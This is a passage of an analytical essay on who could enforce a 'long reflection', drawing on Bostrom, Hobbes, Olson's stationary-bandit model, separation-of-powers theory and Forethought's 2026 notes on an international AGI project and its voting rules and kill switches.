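Bostrom estimates that improving people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If the number needed could be anything from one to the number of people now in the residual, with each factor of ten equally likely, then halving the residual removes $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.3$ of a factor of ten from the range. That is 10% of the risk if the range covers three factors of ten, and 5% if it covers six. He thinks a general halt to technology is no better, since it would be hardly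 realistic and might itself be an existential catastrophe.

He concludes that a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates how intensive the policing could be with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a police unit or a drone. He says monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is roughly $1.1 trillion a year, which was under 1% of world output at purchasing-power parity and slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate of the current cost.

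Policing within states would not restrain the states themselves, and Bostrom thinks it could even make conflict between them worse. A global institution would therefore have to forbid dangerous uses of a technology and inspect everyone, perhaps keeping nuclear weapons of its own in case a state broke the ban. He notes that, under his hypothesis, a single superpower could also do this job if it were dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency. He also doubts that people could wait for a clear threat before building such a system, because building it would take years and the warning might come only hours or days ahead.

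Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a bad ideology or a special interest captured it, "it could be game over for political progress". Even a system kept on standby would risk what he calls turnkey totalitarianism. He doesn't say whether the protection is worth these risks, and claims only to have found a neglected reason for strengthening policing and governance.

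That reason supports a power to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes, such as destroying a city. The enforcer of a long reflection would also need to stop acts that many people support. Claiming another solar system might have hundreds of millions of supporters, and stopping them would mean overruling a large part of humanity.

### What the regress proves

Bostrom argues for a capacity for strong enforcement but leaves open who should hold it. He suggests that a surveillance system might require permission from several independent parties to operate, which would divide power in the way Hobbes warned against. To show that strong enforcement needs a single undivided enforcer, a Hobbesian would have to rely on the regress, which does not seem strong enough.

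The fifth step is the weak one. There are finitely many people and institutions, so if each can be limited by something, a chain of limiters must eventually return to one it already includes. For example, a court may be able to limit a president, who can limit an army, which could close the court. So either somebody is unlimited or the limits run in a circle, and the regress argument doesn't show which. Hobbes rules out the circle because he believes "powers divided mutually destroy each other". That is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence from actual governments.

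The second step is doubtful too. A court that can free a prisoner is stronger than the ruler in that one matter, if the jailers obey it, but it may have no other power. Hobbes could reply that the real sovereigns are then the jailers, or whoever they obey. But if "sovereign" just means whoever prevails in the end, every country has one by definition, and that doesn't settle whether one man or one assembly should have unlimited power. Sparta's ephors served for only a year, so by Hobbes's reasoning sovereignty lay with the citizens who elected them, and a government full of limits would count as absolute.

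The regress does establish that every dispute must end somehow, if only because people give up. It does not follow that one authority must end them all, just as the fact that every journey ends somewhere does not mean that all journeys end in the same place. Courts end some disputes and elections end others, while some go on for generations without violence.

Some disputes also end in deadlock, which can be fatal to an ordinary government. Hobbes describes a sovereign who sees a war coming and cannot get the money to prepare for it. But deadlock among the enforcers over whether to permit an irreversible move would be harmless, because the move would not happen and people could go on deliberating, provided the enforcers could still act together quickly enough to stop someone who never asked for permission.

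## A secure ruler's self-interest: the stationary bandit

Hobbes preferred monarchs partly because he thought no king could be rich if his subjects were poor. Locke made a similar point less flatteringly when he remarked that an owner protects his working animals for profit. Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this idea. If Olson is right, people who depend on an enforcer's will don't have to rely on its virtue, because protecting them is in its own interest.

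### Why a bandit settles down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) says the idea came to him by chance while he was reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. Warlords like Feng taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. Yet most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army Feng defeated. This is puzzling at first, because a roving bandit robs people and leaves, while a warlord takes from them every year.

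According to Olson, a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. People who expect to lose whatever they make produce very little, so there is little to steal. A bandit who seizes a territory and keeps other thieves out can do better by taking a regular share of what people produce. Because they keep the rest, they have a reason to work and save, which gives him more to tax the next year. He will also forbid murder, because it reduces the number of taxpayers, and he will pay for public goods such as order whenever they raise his tax revenue by more than they cost. Olson calls him a stationary bandit and compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk.

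Olson thinks most governments began in this way. In a band of a few families, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace, so the families can keep order by agreement. In a society of a million people, someone who helps to keep order bears the whole burden of his effort and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Olson knows of no large society that obtained order by agreement, and concludes that order there came from whoever could organize the most violence.

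### The ruler's arithmetic

Olson and Martin McGuire turned this argument into a mathematical model in 1996, which McGuire (2001) restates in *Failures in Governance*. Let $G$ be spending on public goods, and let $Y(G)$ be potential output, which is what the economy would produce with those public goods if taxes discouraged nobody. At a tax rate $t$, the economy produces only a share $r(t)$ of its potential. The ruler collects $t\,r(t)\,Y(G)$ in taxes and pays for the public goods out of that, so he chooses $t$ and $G$ to maximize

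$$t\,r(t)\,Y(G) - G.$$

Suppose that $r(t) = 1 - t$, so that a 30% tax reduces output to 70% of its potential. Revenue is then proportional to $t(1-t)$, which is largest when the tax rate is one half. At a higher rate, the ruler would take a larger share of output but collect less, because output would be too small. At one half, the economy produces half of its potential, and the ruler collects a quarter of potential output.

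Another unit of public goods costs him one unit and raises his revenue by $Y'(G)/4$, so he stops spending when $Y'(G) = 4$. At that point, one more unit of spending would still add two units to actual output, since the economy produces only half of its potential. Olson's general rule is that a ruler stops when the last unit he spends adds the reciprocal of his share to national income. A ruler who receives half of any increase stops when the last unit adds two, and one who receives a third stops when it adds three. Spending more would benefit his subjects but leave him worse off.

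A majority that rules only for its own benefit has the same power to tax, but its members also earn wages and profits, which fall when taxes discourage production. If a ruling group earns a fraction $F$ of market income, its total share of output is $S = F + (1-F)t$. The group maximizes $S\,r(t)\,Y(G) - G$, so it chooses a lower tax rate than the autocrat and buys more public goods. The table shows an example with potential output $40\sqrt{G}$ and, as before, $r(t) = 1-t$.

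| Who rules | Tax rate | Public goods | Actual output | Kept from taxes by the rulers | Market income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autocrat with no market income | 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| A group earning a fifth of market income | 37.5% | 39 | 156 | 20 | 98 |
| A group earning a third or more | 25% | 56 | 225 | 0 | 169 |

In the last row, the rulers tax only to pay for public goods. As Azfar and McGuire (2001) explain in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, a ruling group with a large enough stake in the economy treats outsiders as well as it treats its own members. The one-third threshold is specific to this example.

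The autocrat's subjects keep less than a third of what people keep in the last row. But without public goods, this economy would produce nothing, and Olson claims only that a stationary bandit is much better than anarchy.

He also does not claim that democracies always do better than autocrats. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so by his rule it has no reason to stop seeking favors until they cost society at least a hundred times what it gains. A small faction that merely influenced an enforcer might therefore do more damage for each dollar it gained than a dictator who kept all the revenue.

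### How long the ruler expects to last

The model leaves out the ruler's prospects of staying in power. In a later version, *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, McGuire (2015) explicitly assumes that the king keeps his power indefinitely and spends nothing to keep it. Olson's verbal argument depends heavily on this assumption. An autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year, which makes him a roving bandit again.

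Suppose an asset yields the ruler $y$ a year in tax, starting now, or $A$ if he seizes it today. Let $\delta$ be his yearly discount factor, meaning what a unit of income next year is worth to him today. The tax payments are then worth $y/(1-\delta)$ in total, so he leaves the asset alone only if

$$\frac{y}{1-\delta} \geq A, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \geq 1 - \frac{y}{A}.$$

If the asset yields 5 a year in tax or 60 at once, the ruler will prefer to tax it only if $\delta$ is at least about 0.917. $\delta$ reflects both his impatience and his risk of losing power. A ruler who values guaranteed income next year at 97% of the same income this year will seize the asset if he thinks his chance of losing power is more than about 5.5% a year.

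Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why many people used to favor dynasties. A king who cares about his heirs plans further ahead. But an absolute ruler cannot give anyone else the power to install his successor, because that person could also use it to remove him. Autocracies are therefore prone to succession crises, and Olson says history contains no long, unbroken series of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property.

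Even a patient ruler faces the problem Weingast described, that his promise not to confiscate is hard to believe. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2002) adds that citizens cannot easily buy him out, since once he has given up power he cannot make them keep paying. Repeated dealings help, because a ruler who cheats once may lose a lot later, but only if there isn't too much to seize at once. In Acemoglu's model, taxes may have to discourage investment, because higher output would tempt the ruler to take everything. Constitutions can sometimes make the ruler's promise believable, if citizens can enforce them.

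The enforcer of a long reflection would face a very large temptation of this kind. If claiming the resources of space for itself were worth 1,000 years of revenue, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.999 for the revenue alone to hold it back. An enforcer that has to stand down when the reflection ends will also have a short horizon in its last years, which will give it the incentives of a roving bandit. People could avoid this by giving it an unlimited term, but then they would be relying on its expectation of never having to leave.

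### Evidence from the Congo and from dictators' tenure

Some of the best evidence for Olson's explanation of why bandits settle comes from eastern Congo, where many armed groups operate beyond the government's control. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) compares coltan with gold. Coltan, an ore used in making electronics, is too bulky to hide, while gold is easy to hide. When demand for coltan rose, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, set up illegal customs posts and provided protection. When demand for gold rose, they settled instead in the villages where people spent their income from gold, and introduced taxes, mining permits and administrations there. An earlier version, *On the origin of states* (Sanchez de la Sierra, 2015), used village-level data whose collection he organized over time in 380 war-torn areas.

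The contrast between the minerals makes this convincing. A rise in the price of either would attract thieves, but the groups settled wherever they could see the income and tax it. A stationary bandit from a militia or the Congolese army also made people better off, although Sánchez de la Sierra cautions that this depends on what the armed group wants.

An international military operation later let researchers test how much a ruler's time horizon matters. By 2009, rebels were taxing, administering and protecting some remote villages. The operation then made regular taxation there impossible, but the rebels could still attack. According to *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), the rebels began to plunder the villagers they had been taxing. One villager told the researchers that armed men who do not control a village for long prefer to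 pillage, because "there is nothing for them to save".

*On the Ends of the State*, an earlier version of this research by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, concludes that armed actors refrain from arbitrary theft "if, and only if" they are secure in their ability to steal over a long period. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one operation. Rebels who have just lost their villages may also attack out of revenge, or because they suspect the villagers of helping the other side. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of trying to tame an enforcer by taking away its income while leaving it armed.

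The evidence on national rulers is less clear. In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996), Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer, Stephen Knack and Olson himself found that property and contract rights tended to be more secure under autocrats who had ruled longer, as the theory predicts. Among democracies, these rights were more secure in those that had lasted longer. But the causation may run partly the other way, since an autocrat who respects property may make fewer enemies and so stay in power longer.

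Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden reached a much less favorable conclusion in *The Dictator Effect* (2015), finding that long years in office were bad for economic growth and the quality of institutions.

These results can both be true, because the years a ruler has served are a poor guide to the years he expects to have left. A dictator of 80 who has ruled for 35 years probably has a short horizon. Long-serving rulers may also collect cronies whom they have to reward, or stop hearing bad news, and the model leaves out both problems. Testing Olson's theory requires a measure of how long rulers expect to last, which is much harder to observe than how long they have lasted.

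None of these rulers was as secure as an enforcer with power over the whole world might be. Congolese militias have armed rivals, and every national dictator has foreign ones. So the evidence mostly concerns rulers with some reason to fear losing power, and it is less informative about rulers who have less to fear.

### When prosperity threatens the ruler

Olson assumes that a settled bandit is better for his subjects than the disorder he replaces. But Boaz Moselle and Benjamin Polak (2001) argue in *A Model of a Predatory State* that a predatory state can leave people worse off than anarchy would. For example, people might produce 80 under anarchy and lose 20 to bandits, leaving them with 60. A ruler who keeps order might raise output to 100 but take half of it, leaving them with 50. Order makes people more productive, but it also makes them easier to tax, so rising output doesn't prove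 that a ruler has helped them.

Acemoglu (2005) finds in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* that a ruler can be too weak as well as too strong. In one version of the model, citizens can hide part of their output, though they lose some of it by doing so, and this limits how much the ruler can tax them. If hiding is very easy, the ruler collects too little to make investing in public goods worthwhile for him. If it is very hard, he taxes so heavily that citizens stop investing. The best results come in between, and the same is true when the ruler is limited by how easily citizens can replace him. A world enforcer would probably be at the strong end of this range, because people could not move their work or wealth beyond its reach.

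Some unchecked rulers have nonetheless presided over rapid growth. According to Acemoglu, General Park of South Korea used state resources to industrialize the country in alliance with its large business groups, as long as those groups did not threaten his political power.

That qualification is a serious problem for Olson's theory. A larger economy brings a ruler more revenue, but growth can also create people who are able to replace him. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model this conflict in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). In the model, new technologies and institutions can erode the advantages that keep an elite in power, so an elite that fears replacement may block them even though they would make the country richer. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed industrialization in the nineteenth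 century, while Britain, Germany and the United States industrialized.

In their model, elites are most likely to block development at intermediate levels of security, when they face little political competition but could still lose their position if conditions changed. An elite that faces strong competition does not block development because it would be thrown out for doing so, and a deeply entrenched elite has no need to because it will stay in power anyway. More security therefore does not always make a ruler behave better. Making an insecure ruler somewhat more secure might protect his subjects' property while giving him a reason to stop them from inventing things.

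The ruler's interest in total output also gives him no reason to protect any particular subject. *Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2007) models two oligarchs who would both be richer if neither preyed on the other, although each gains by preying. They can appoint a dictator to stop the preying. A weak dictator, whom either oligarch can remove alone, cannot restrain them. A strong dictator, whom they can remove only by acting together, does restrain them, but he can expropriate one of them as long as he keeps the other satisfied.

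The oligarchs may therefore choose the weak dictator even though they would be better off in total with the strong one. They can replace a weak dictator with a strong one later, but they can't easily go back. Guriev and Sonin illustrate the risk with Russia, where most oligarchs supported Vladimir Putin's presidential bid because he promised law and order. One banker estimated that he and six others had controlled half of the economy in 1996. Two of the seven later went into exile and another went to prison.

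Governments choosing an enforcer to protect a long reflection would be in a similar position. If any one of them could dismiss the enforcer, it would not stop that government from making an irreversible move. If they could dismiss it only by acting together, it could play them off against one another.

### Would a stationary bandit protect a debate?

A stationary bandit would willingly do part of the enforcer's job. Anyone who claimed the galaxy or built a dominant superintelligence would threaten his revenue and his position, so he would try to stop them. But the enforcer must also leave the debate alone and accept its outcome, and self-interest gives the bandit much less reason to do that.

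The ruler pays for public goods because they raise taxable income. A debate about what kind of future would be best may add very little to that income, and it could produce rivals or even persuade people that nobody should hold his position. Suppose again that he values next year's income at 97% of this year's and has a 98% chance of surviving each year in office. His position is then worth about 20 years of income. If open debate lowered his chance of survival to 97%, his position would be worth only about 17 years of income, so he would tolerate the debate only if it raised his yearly income by about 20%. A ruler with only an 80% chance of surviving each year would need an increase of about 4% to offset the same loss of one percentage point.

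So a ruler who expects to stay in power for a long time has more reason to take care of his subjects' property, but also more to lose from their debates. The exception is a ruler so entrenched that no debate could endanger him. He could safely let people say what they liked, but he would have no selfish reason to do what they decided.

Real dictators sometimes permit a fair amount of criticism. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin (2009) argue that dictators do this because they need information about their own officials. A dictator cannot watch every official, and officials have little reason to report their own failures. Free media expose those failures, which lets him reward good work, but they also make it easier for citizens to organize against him. A dictator who lives on oil revenue has less need for a competent bureaucracy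 and more reason to avoid that risk. Using data that follow countries over time, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that media were less free where there was more oil, especially in undemocratic countries.

This gives some support to the hope that a selfish enforcer would tolerate discussion, but he might not tolerate the kind a long reflection needs. People would have to be free to ask whether he should be in power, and a dictator can learn which officials are stealing without letting journalists ask that. His tolerance also depends on his needing officials who do their jobs well, so it could disappear if he found another source of income or no longer needed his subjects' labor.

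He might also make it harder for people to try out different ways of living, as MacAskill hopes they will during the reflection. Azfar and McGuire consider an autocrat who lets one region elect its own government, with full power to tax and spend for the benefit of its people. They show that this government would choose not to tax or spend at all, because the autocrat has already set taxes so high that any further tax would do more harm than the public goods it funded would do good. In the first row of the table above, each additional unit that a local council raised would cost its people two units of after-tax income and give them back only one in public goods. The model counts only material income, so a community that valued self-government for its own sake might still pay for it, but only out of the income the autocrat had left it.

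## Dividing the enforcer's powers

Plato, Hobbes and Olson all leave the enforcer's power undivided. The French writer Montesquieu, and later Madison, would divide it so that nobody in the government could rule without the help of people who have reasons to refuse.

In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argues that anyone who has power tends to abuse it until he meets a limit, and that only another power can supply that limit. He distinguishes the powers to make laws, carry them out and judge disputes, and warns that all would be lost if the same man or body held all three. Laffont quotes this warning in *Multiregulation and Development* (2000).

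Montesquieu also thinks that combining just two of the powers can be enough for tyranny. A ruler who both makes and carries out the laws can make tyrannical laws to carry out tyrannically, and a judge who also commands the police can act as an oppressor. He wants the legislature to vote money for only a year at a time, because an executive with permanent funds no longer depends on it. He admits that three powers which check one another might come to a standstill, but he expects events to force them to move together, which Hobbes would have considered wishful.

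Critics of the proposed American constitution complained that it mixed the powers Montesquieu had separated, for example by giving the president a veto over laws. Madison replied in *Federalist 47* that Montesquieu had only meant to stop one department from holding the whole power of another. He thought some mixing was necessary, because a department with no say in the others' business cannot resist them. In *Federalist 48*, he dismissed purely written limits as "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution declared the departments separate, yet its legislature had often decided matters that belonged to the courts. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, which checked whether officials were keeping to the state constitution, found that the legislature had repeatedly violated it.

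Madison considered asking the people to settle such disputes but rejected the idea in the next two papers, partly because he thought popular legislators would dominate any convention. His solution, in *Federalist 51*, gives each officer the means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who wants to be important will defend the Senate's powers, because he loses importance when the Senate loses power. This works on vain and ambitious people, whom Plato's examiners would have tried to exclude.

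### Why both bodies must agree

Madison's scheme separates offices and gives each a share in the others' decisions. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) model elected officials who want to enrich themselves, and conclude that separating powers protects voters only with appropriate checks and balances.

They start from the premise that elections alone do not stop officials from stealing. Voters can dismiss an official who steals, but like Olson's bandit, he will take everything at once unless staying in office is worth more to him. Voters therefore have to make the office worth keeping. As a simplified example, suppose taxes can raise at most 100 a year, the services people want cost 40, and officials value next year's income at 80% of this year's.

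- **One official controls everything.** He could collect 100, pocket it and leave. If voters let him keep $r$ a year for as long as he stays, his job is worth $r/(1-0.8) = 5r$ to him, so he behaves only if $5r \geq 100$. Voters lose 20 a year.
- **Two officials can each draw on the treasury alone.** Each could take whatever the other leaves, so each behaves only if $5r \geq 100 - r$, which makes $r$ about 16.7. Voters lose 33 a year.
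- **Two officials must both consent.** The executive fixes how much to collect, and the legislature decides how to spend it. The executive gains nothing by collecting more than voters want, because the legislature would keep the extra. It therefore collects only $40 + r$, which is the most the legislature could steal. The legislature behaves if $5r \geq 40 + r$, so voters lose 10 a year.

Separation therefore makes things worse in the middle case, where each official can help himself without the other's consent. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1996) call this a "common pool" problem in *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, an earlier version of the work, and warn that parliamentary systems need appointment rules that prevent collusion. In the example, two officials who made a secret deal could collect 100 and share it, and the voters would again lose 20 a year.

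Dividing an enforcer into separate agencies helps only if they need one another's consent to act. If two armed agencies could each act on their own judgment, either could abuse its power, and each might hurry to do so before the other did.

### Making capture more expensive

Those who want to make a forbidden move may try to bribe the officials meant to stop them. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting information among several regulators can protect against this, even if every one of them is corruptible.

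In a simple version from Laffont, a government pays a firm to produce something, but only the firm knows whether its costs are low or high. A low-cost firm can claim to have high costs and keep the difference. The government therefore hires a regulator, who sometimes finds proof that costs are low, and the firm offers him a bribe to hide it. To keep him honest, the government must reward him for producing the proof with at least as much as the bribe is worth to him.

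Suppose hiding the proof is worth 100 to the firm, and a bribe loses half its value because the regulator has to conceal it. The reward must then be 50. Suppose also that two sources can provide evidence about a low-cost firm. Both yield proof 40% of the time, only the first does 20% of the time, only the second does 20%, and neither does in the remaining 20%.

A single regulator with access to both sources has proof 80% of the time, so keeping him honest costs $0.8 \times 50 = 40$ on average. If each source instead goes to a different regulator, and neither knows what the other has found, a bribe can work only in the 40% of cases in which exactly one of them has proof. When both have proof, bribing one achieves nothing because the other will report. Keeping both honest therefore costs $0.4 \times 50 = 20$ on average. If the two sources always agreed, keeping the regulators honest would cost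 nothing.

The saving disappears if the regulators collude, or if they learn each other's findings in time to coordinate their demands. Laffont thinks this division would be most valuable, but also hardest to maintain, in countries where bribery is easy to conceal. He also warns that officials who supervise one another can easily trade favors, which is a problem for Madison's proposal that each department watch the others.

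A little direct evidence comes from Marín Uribe and Sicotte (2003), *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, which studied how investors reacted when the United States replaced one maritime agency with two. Investors expected the split to hurt ocean carriers, which the agency had regulated, and there was some evidence that exporting industries gained. This fits the theory, although the study covers a single case and measures what investors expected, not how the new agencies behaved.

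Dividing the work between officials who act at different times may also help. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, compare a single monitor who inspects a dangerous firm before and after an accident with two monitors who split these jobs. The single monitor can spread his bribes over more occasions, which makes them easier to hide. With two monitors, the later one may expose both the firm's carelessness and the earlier one's corruption. Canada moved toward this kind of separation when it took the investigation of air accidents away from the department that licensed the airlines and ran the airports.

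An inspector who arrives after an irreversible move is too late to save a long reflection. He could still investigate the enforcer's own interventions, for example by checking whether a laboratory it destroyed had been building what the enforcer claimed, but only if the enforcer had not destroyed the evidence too.

### Parties, emergencies and impatient voters

Madison assumed that ambition would lead politicians to defend the powers of their office. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that it leads them to support their party instead. American politicians' careers depend on their party's reputation, so a senator gains little by defending the Senate against a president of his own party. Levinson and Pildes therefore expect the branches to check each other when different parties control them, and to cooperate when one party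 controls them all. They cite David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's finding that Congress gives the executive less discretion under divided government.

Madison reported a similar problem in *Federalist 50*. He wrote that Pennsylvania's Council of Censors had split into two fixed parties, with the same members opposing each other in vote after vote, and that some of its leading members had served in the government the council was judging.

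One remedy is to give powers directly to the opposition. In the German parliament, for example, a quarter of the members can force an inquiry. This only works if there is an opposition, and an enforcer of a long reflection might not have one. People who strongly believe in the reflection would be the most likely to apply for all of the enforcer's offices. Even without a formal party, they could behave like one, and they might see a colleague who questioned an intervention as a traitor to the cause.

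Checks on an enforcer are even harder to maintain in an emergency. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also legal scholars, argue that legislators and judges can do little to restrain a modern executive in a crisis, because they know less, act more slowly, and fear being blamed if delay leads to disaster. In 2008, Congress rejected the first bill to rescue the banks, but within days it passed a revised one that let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy mortgage assets, but soon used much of it to buy shares in banks.

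Posner and Vermeule think that elections, public opinion and the need to be believed restrain American presidents when the law does not, so they do not conclude that presidents are tyrants. But like Popper's elections, these restraints come too late once an enforcer has made an irreversible move. The enforcer of a long reflection would also work in something like a permanent emergency, because a forbidden launch might always be hours away.

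Forteza and Pereyra (2017) model an executive who can ask voters for special powers by announcing that a reform is necessary. An executive who likes reform, or who gains enough from power, will make the announcement whether or not the reform is needed, and the voters know this. They may grant the powers anyway, if they already think the reform is probably needed and don't expect the abuses to harm them too much. The result is too much reform and too much self-enrichment. An enforcer's warnings about secret superintelligence projects could have the same effect, since few people could check them.

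Voters may also remove checks when there is no emergency. In 1999, about 72% of those who voted in a Venezuelan referendum approved a constitution that strengthened President Hugo Chávez. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013), Acemoglu, Robinson and Ragnar Torvik argue that such choices can be rational. Checks keep a president from enriching himself, but a wealthy elite can cheaply bribe a president who makes little from his office. Poor voters may therefore prefer to let a president steal from them if he then carries out the redistribution they want instead of selling his policies to the rich.

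The explanation fits best where inequality is high and the elite is well organized. Even if the voters were wrong about what would follow, it shows that people can give up the protection Madison designed without being deceived. People might sincerely prefer a single strong enforcer if they feared that a rich faction would bribe a divided one into letting it claim the galaxy.

### Which parts could rule together?

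An enforcer of deliberation has four main jobs. It must detect preparations for an irreversible move, judge whether a suspected move is forbidden, use force to stop it, and pay for all this. Suppose a separate body does each job. The table shows what any two bodies could do if they colluded while the other two remained honest.

| Colluding pair | What they could do | What might still stop them |
|---|---|---|
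| Force and judgment | Declare an opponent's plans forbidden and attack him with a valid warrant | Inspectors who contradict them in public; lack of money |
| Force and funding | Pay the troops and ignore the judges | Soldiers who refuse orders that no judge has approved |
| Force and detection | Spy on everyone, invent evidence and blackmail judges | Judges who insist on evidence from another source |
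| Detection and judgment | Convict innocent rivals and let an honest force carry out the sentence | Commanders who doubt the verdict |
| Judgment and funding | Acquit their friends and starve the force that might stop them | Inspectors who publish what they find |
| Detection and funding | Hide a friend's preparations and pay for them | Outsiders who notice |

Force and judgment look like the most dangerous powers to combine, because an institution that held both could give orders that appeared lawful to the soldiers who carried them out. An institution that held force and any other power would have some chance of ruling. Force alone might be enough if the troops followed their commander, which is why some governments keep rival armed forces. An institution with detection and judgment could also rule without weapons, as long as the soldiers always obeyed its judges. The same obedience would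 protect people from a commander who had found his own source of money, so training soldiers to respect verdicts removes that danger but makes it easier for the judges to rule.

Dividing the enforcer's work among separate bodies also makes it more likely that the enforcer will fail to stop a forbidden move. Suppose that a faction has a 5% chance of capturing each of the bodies responsible for detection, judgment and force, independently of the others. If the faction needs all three to abuse the enforcer's force, its chance of doing so is one in 8,000. But if it only wants the enforcer to overlook its own forbidden launch, it needs just one of them, and its chance of capturing at least one is about 14%.

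The right arrangement therefore depends on which mistake is worse. Laffont, drawing on work by Raj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares requiring two officials to approve a project with letting either approve it alone. If each official independently approves 10% of bad projects and rejects 10% of good ones, requiring both approvals lets through 1% of the bad projects and 81% of the good ones. Letting either approve lets through 19% of the bad and 99% of the good. Requiring both is better when bad projects are common or very harmful.

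Permission for an irreversible move should therefore need several approvals, since deadlock does no harm there. Raising an alarm should take only one inspector. Several inspectors should watch the same places, and each should be able to report directly to the judges, ideally without knowing what the others have found. Authority to use force is harder to divide, because a wrong attack and a missed launch can both be disastrous. One could let a single judge order a short halt and require several to agree to anything lasting, but this helps only if there is some way to halt a project without destroying it.

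### The first AGI project as a world government

Montesquieu and Madison wrote about governments that already existed. In January 2026, the research organization Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, a set of notes about an enforcer that might arise as a by-product of building AI. Forethought describes most of the notes as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

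In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar assume that developers can make an AGI do what they intend. The project that builds the first AGI must decide whose wishes the AGI should follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AI then improves itself fast enough to produce superintelligence, the board might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, stop every rival project and claim the resources of space. That would make it a de facto world government, even if nobody had meant to create one. Whether to give that power away would be the board's own choice.

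MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that this will happen. It depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how far one project can go without outside help, and nobody knows any of these yet. They think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could take it over first. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

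They would rather have several governments run the project, because if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. But they also say a consortium would have more military power than one country, fewer potential adversaries, and perhaps the whole chip supply chain among its members. So sharing control among governments protects the members from one another, but it also removes much of what could protect everyone else from the project.

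Under the proposed voting rule, each country's votes would be fixed, because otherwise a country that could create digital citizens, or raise children with artificial wombs and robots, might gain power by multiplying its population. Votes would also be weighted, because if each country had one vote, about a hundred small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations change. The notes also propose a time limit on the project's charter.

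Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that refrain from training frontier models without permission and from attacking members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

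Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them.

That second condition is the main limit on American power, but the draft treaty at the end of the note omits it. Without it, the United States would need fewer than 15 more percentage points to reach two-thirds, and it could get them from countries that had bought shares, even if all eight other founders objected. It might not need any other votes if companies and individuals, whose shares carry no votes, bought 22 of the 23 points on sale. If the rule counted only voting shares, the American 52 would then be exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78.

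The note also proposes checks besides voting. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If it proves technically possible, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the AI models, which nobody could use unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These checks are better than written rules alone, because the other founders could use them if the United States tried to take over. The precedent for them is weaker. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that Intelsat, the organization that ran the world's satellite communications network, gave its member states votes according to how much they used the system. Intelsat shows that governments can share an important technology under unequal votes, but nobody could have used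 its satellite network to disarm anyone.

### What protects everyone else

Countries outside the project would receive a share of its profits, paid access to some of its AI, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These terms are partly meant to keep them from being so afraid of a world government run by others that they steal the models, cut corners on safety or attack the data centers.

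The voting rule doesn't make the members keep these promises. Under the draft treaty, a two-thirds vote decides whether a country is in good standing, and a country that loses that status also loses the promises. A two-thirds vote can also amend the treaty. The founders together hold 67% of the vote, just over the threshold, so if they all agreed, they could lawfully withdraw every promise they had made.

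MacAskill and Hadshar partly defend leaving most countries out by counting the people represented. They point out that going from one ruler to a coalition of 100 million people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by about another ten. This is a fair argument about how many moral views would influence the project, but a poor guide to the safety of the billions outside, who could lose everything to a coalition that represented its own citizens perfectly.

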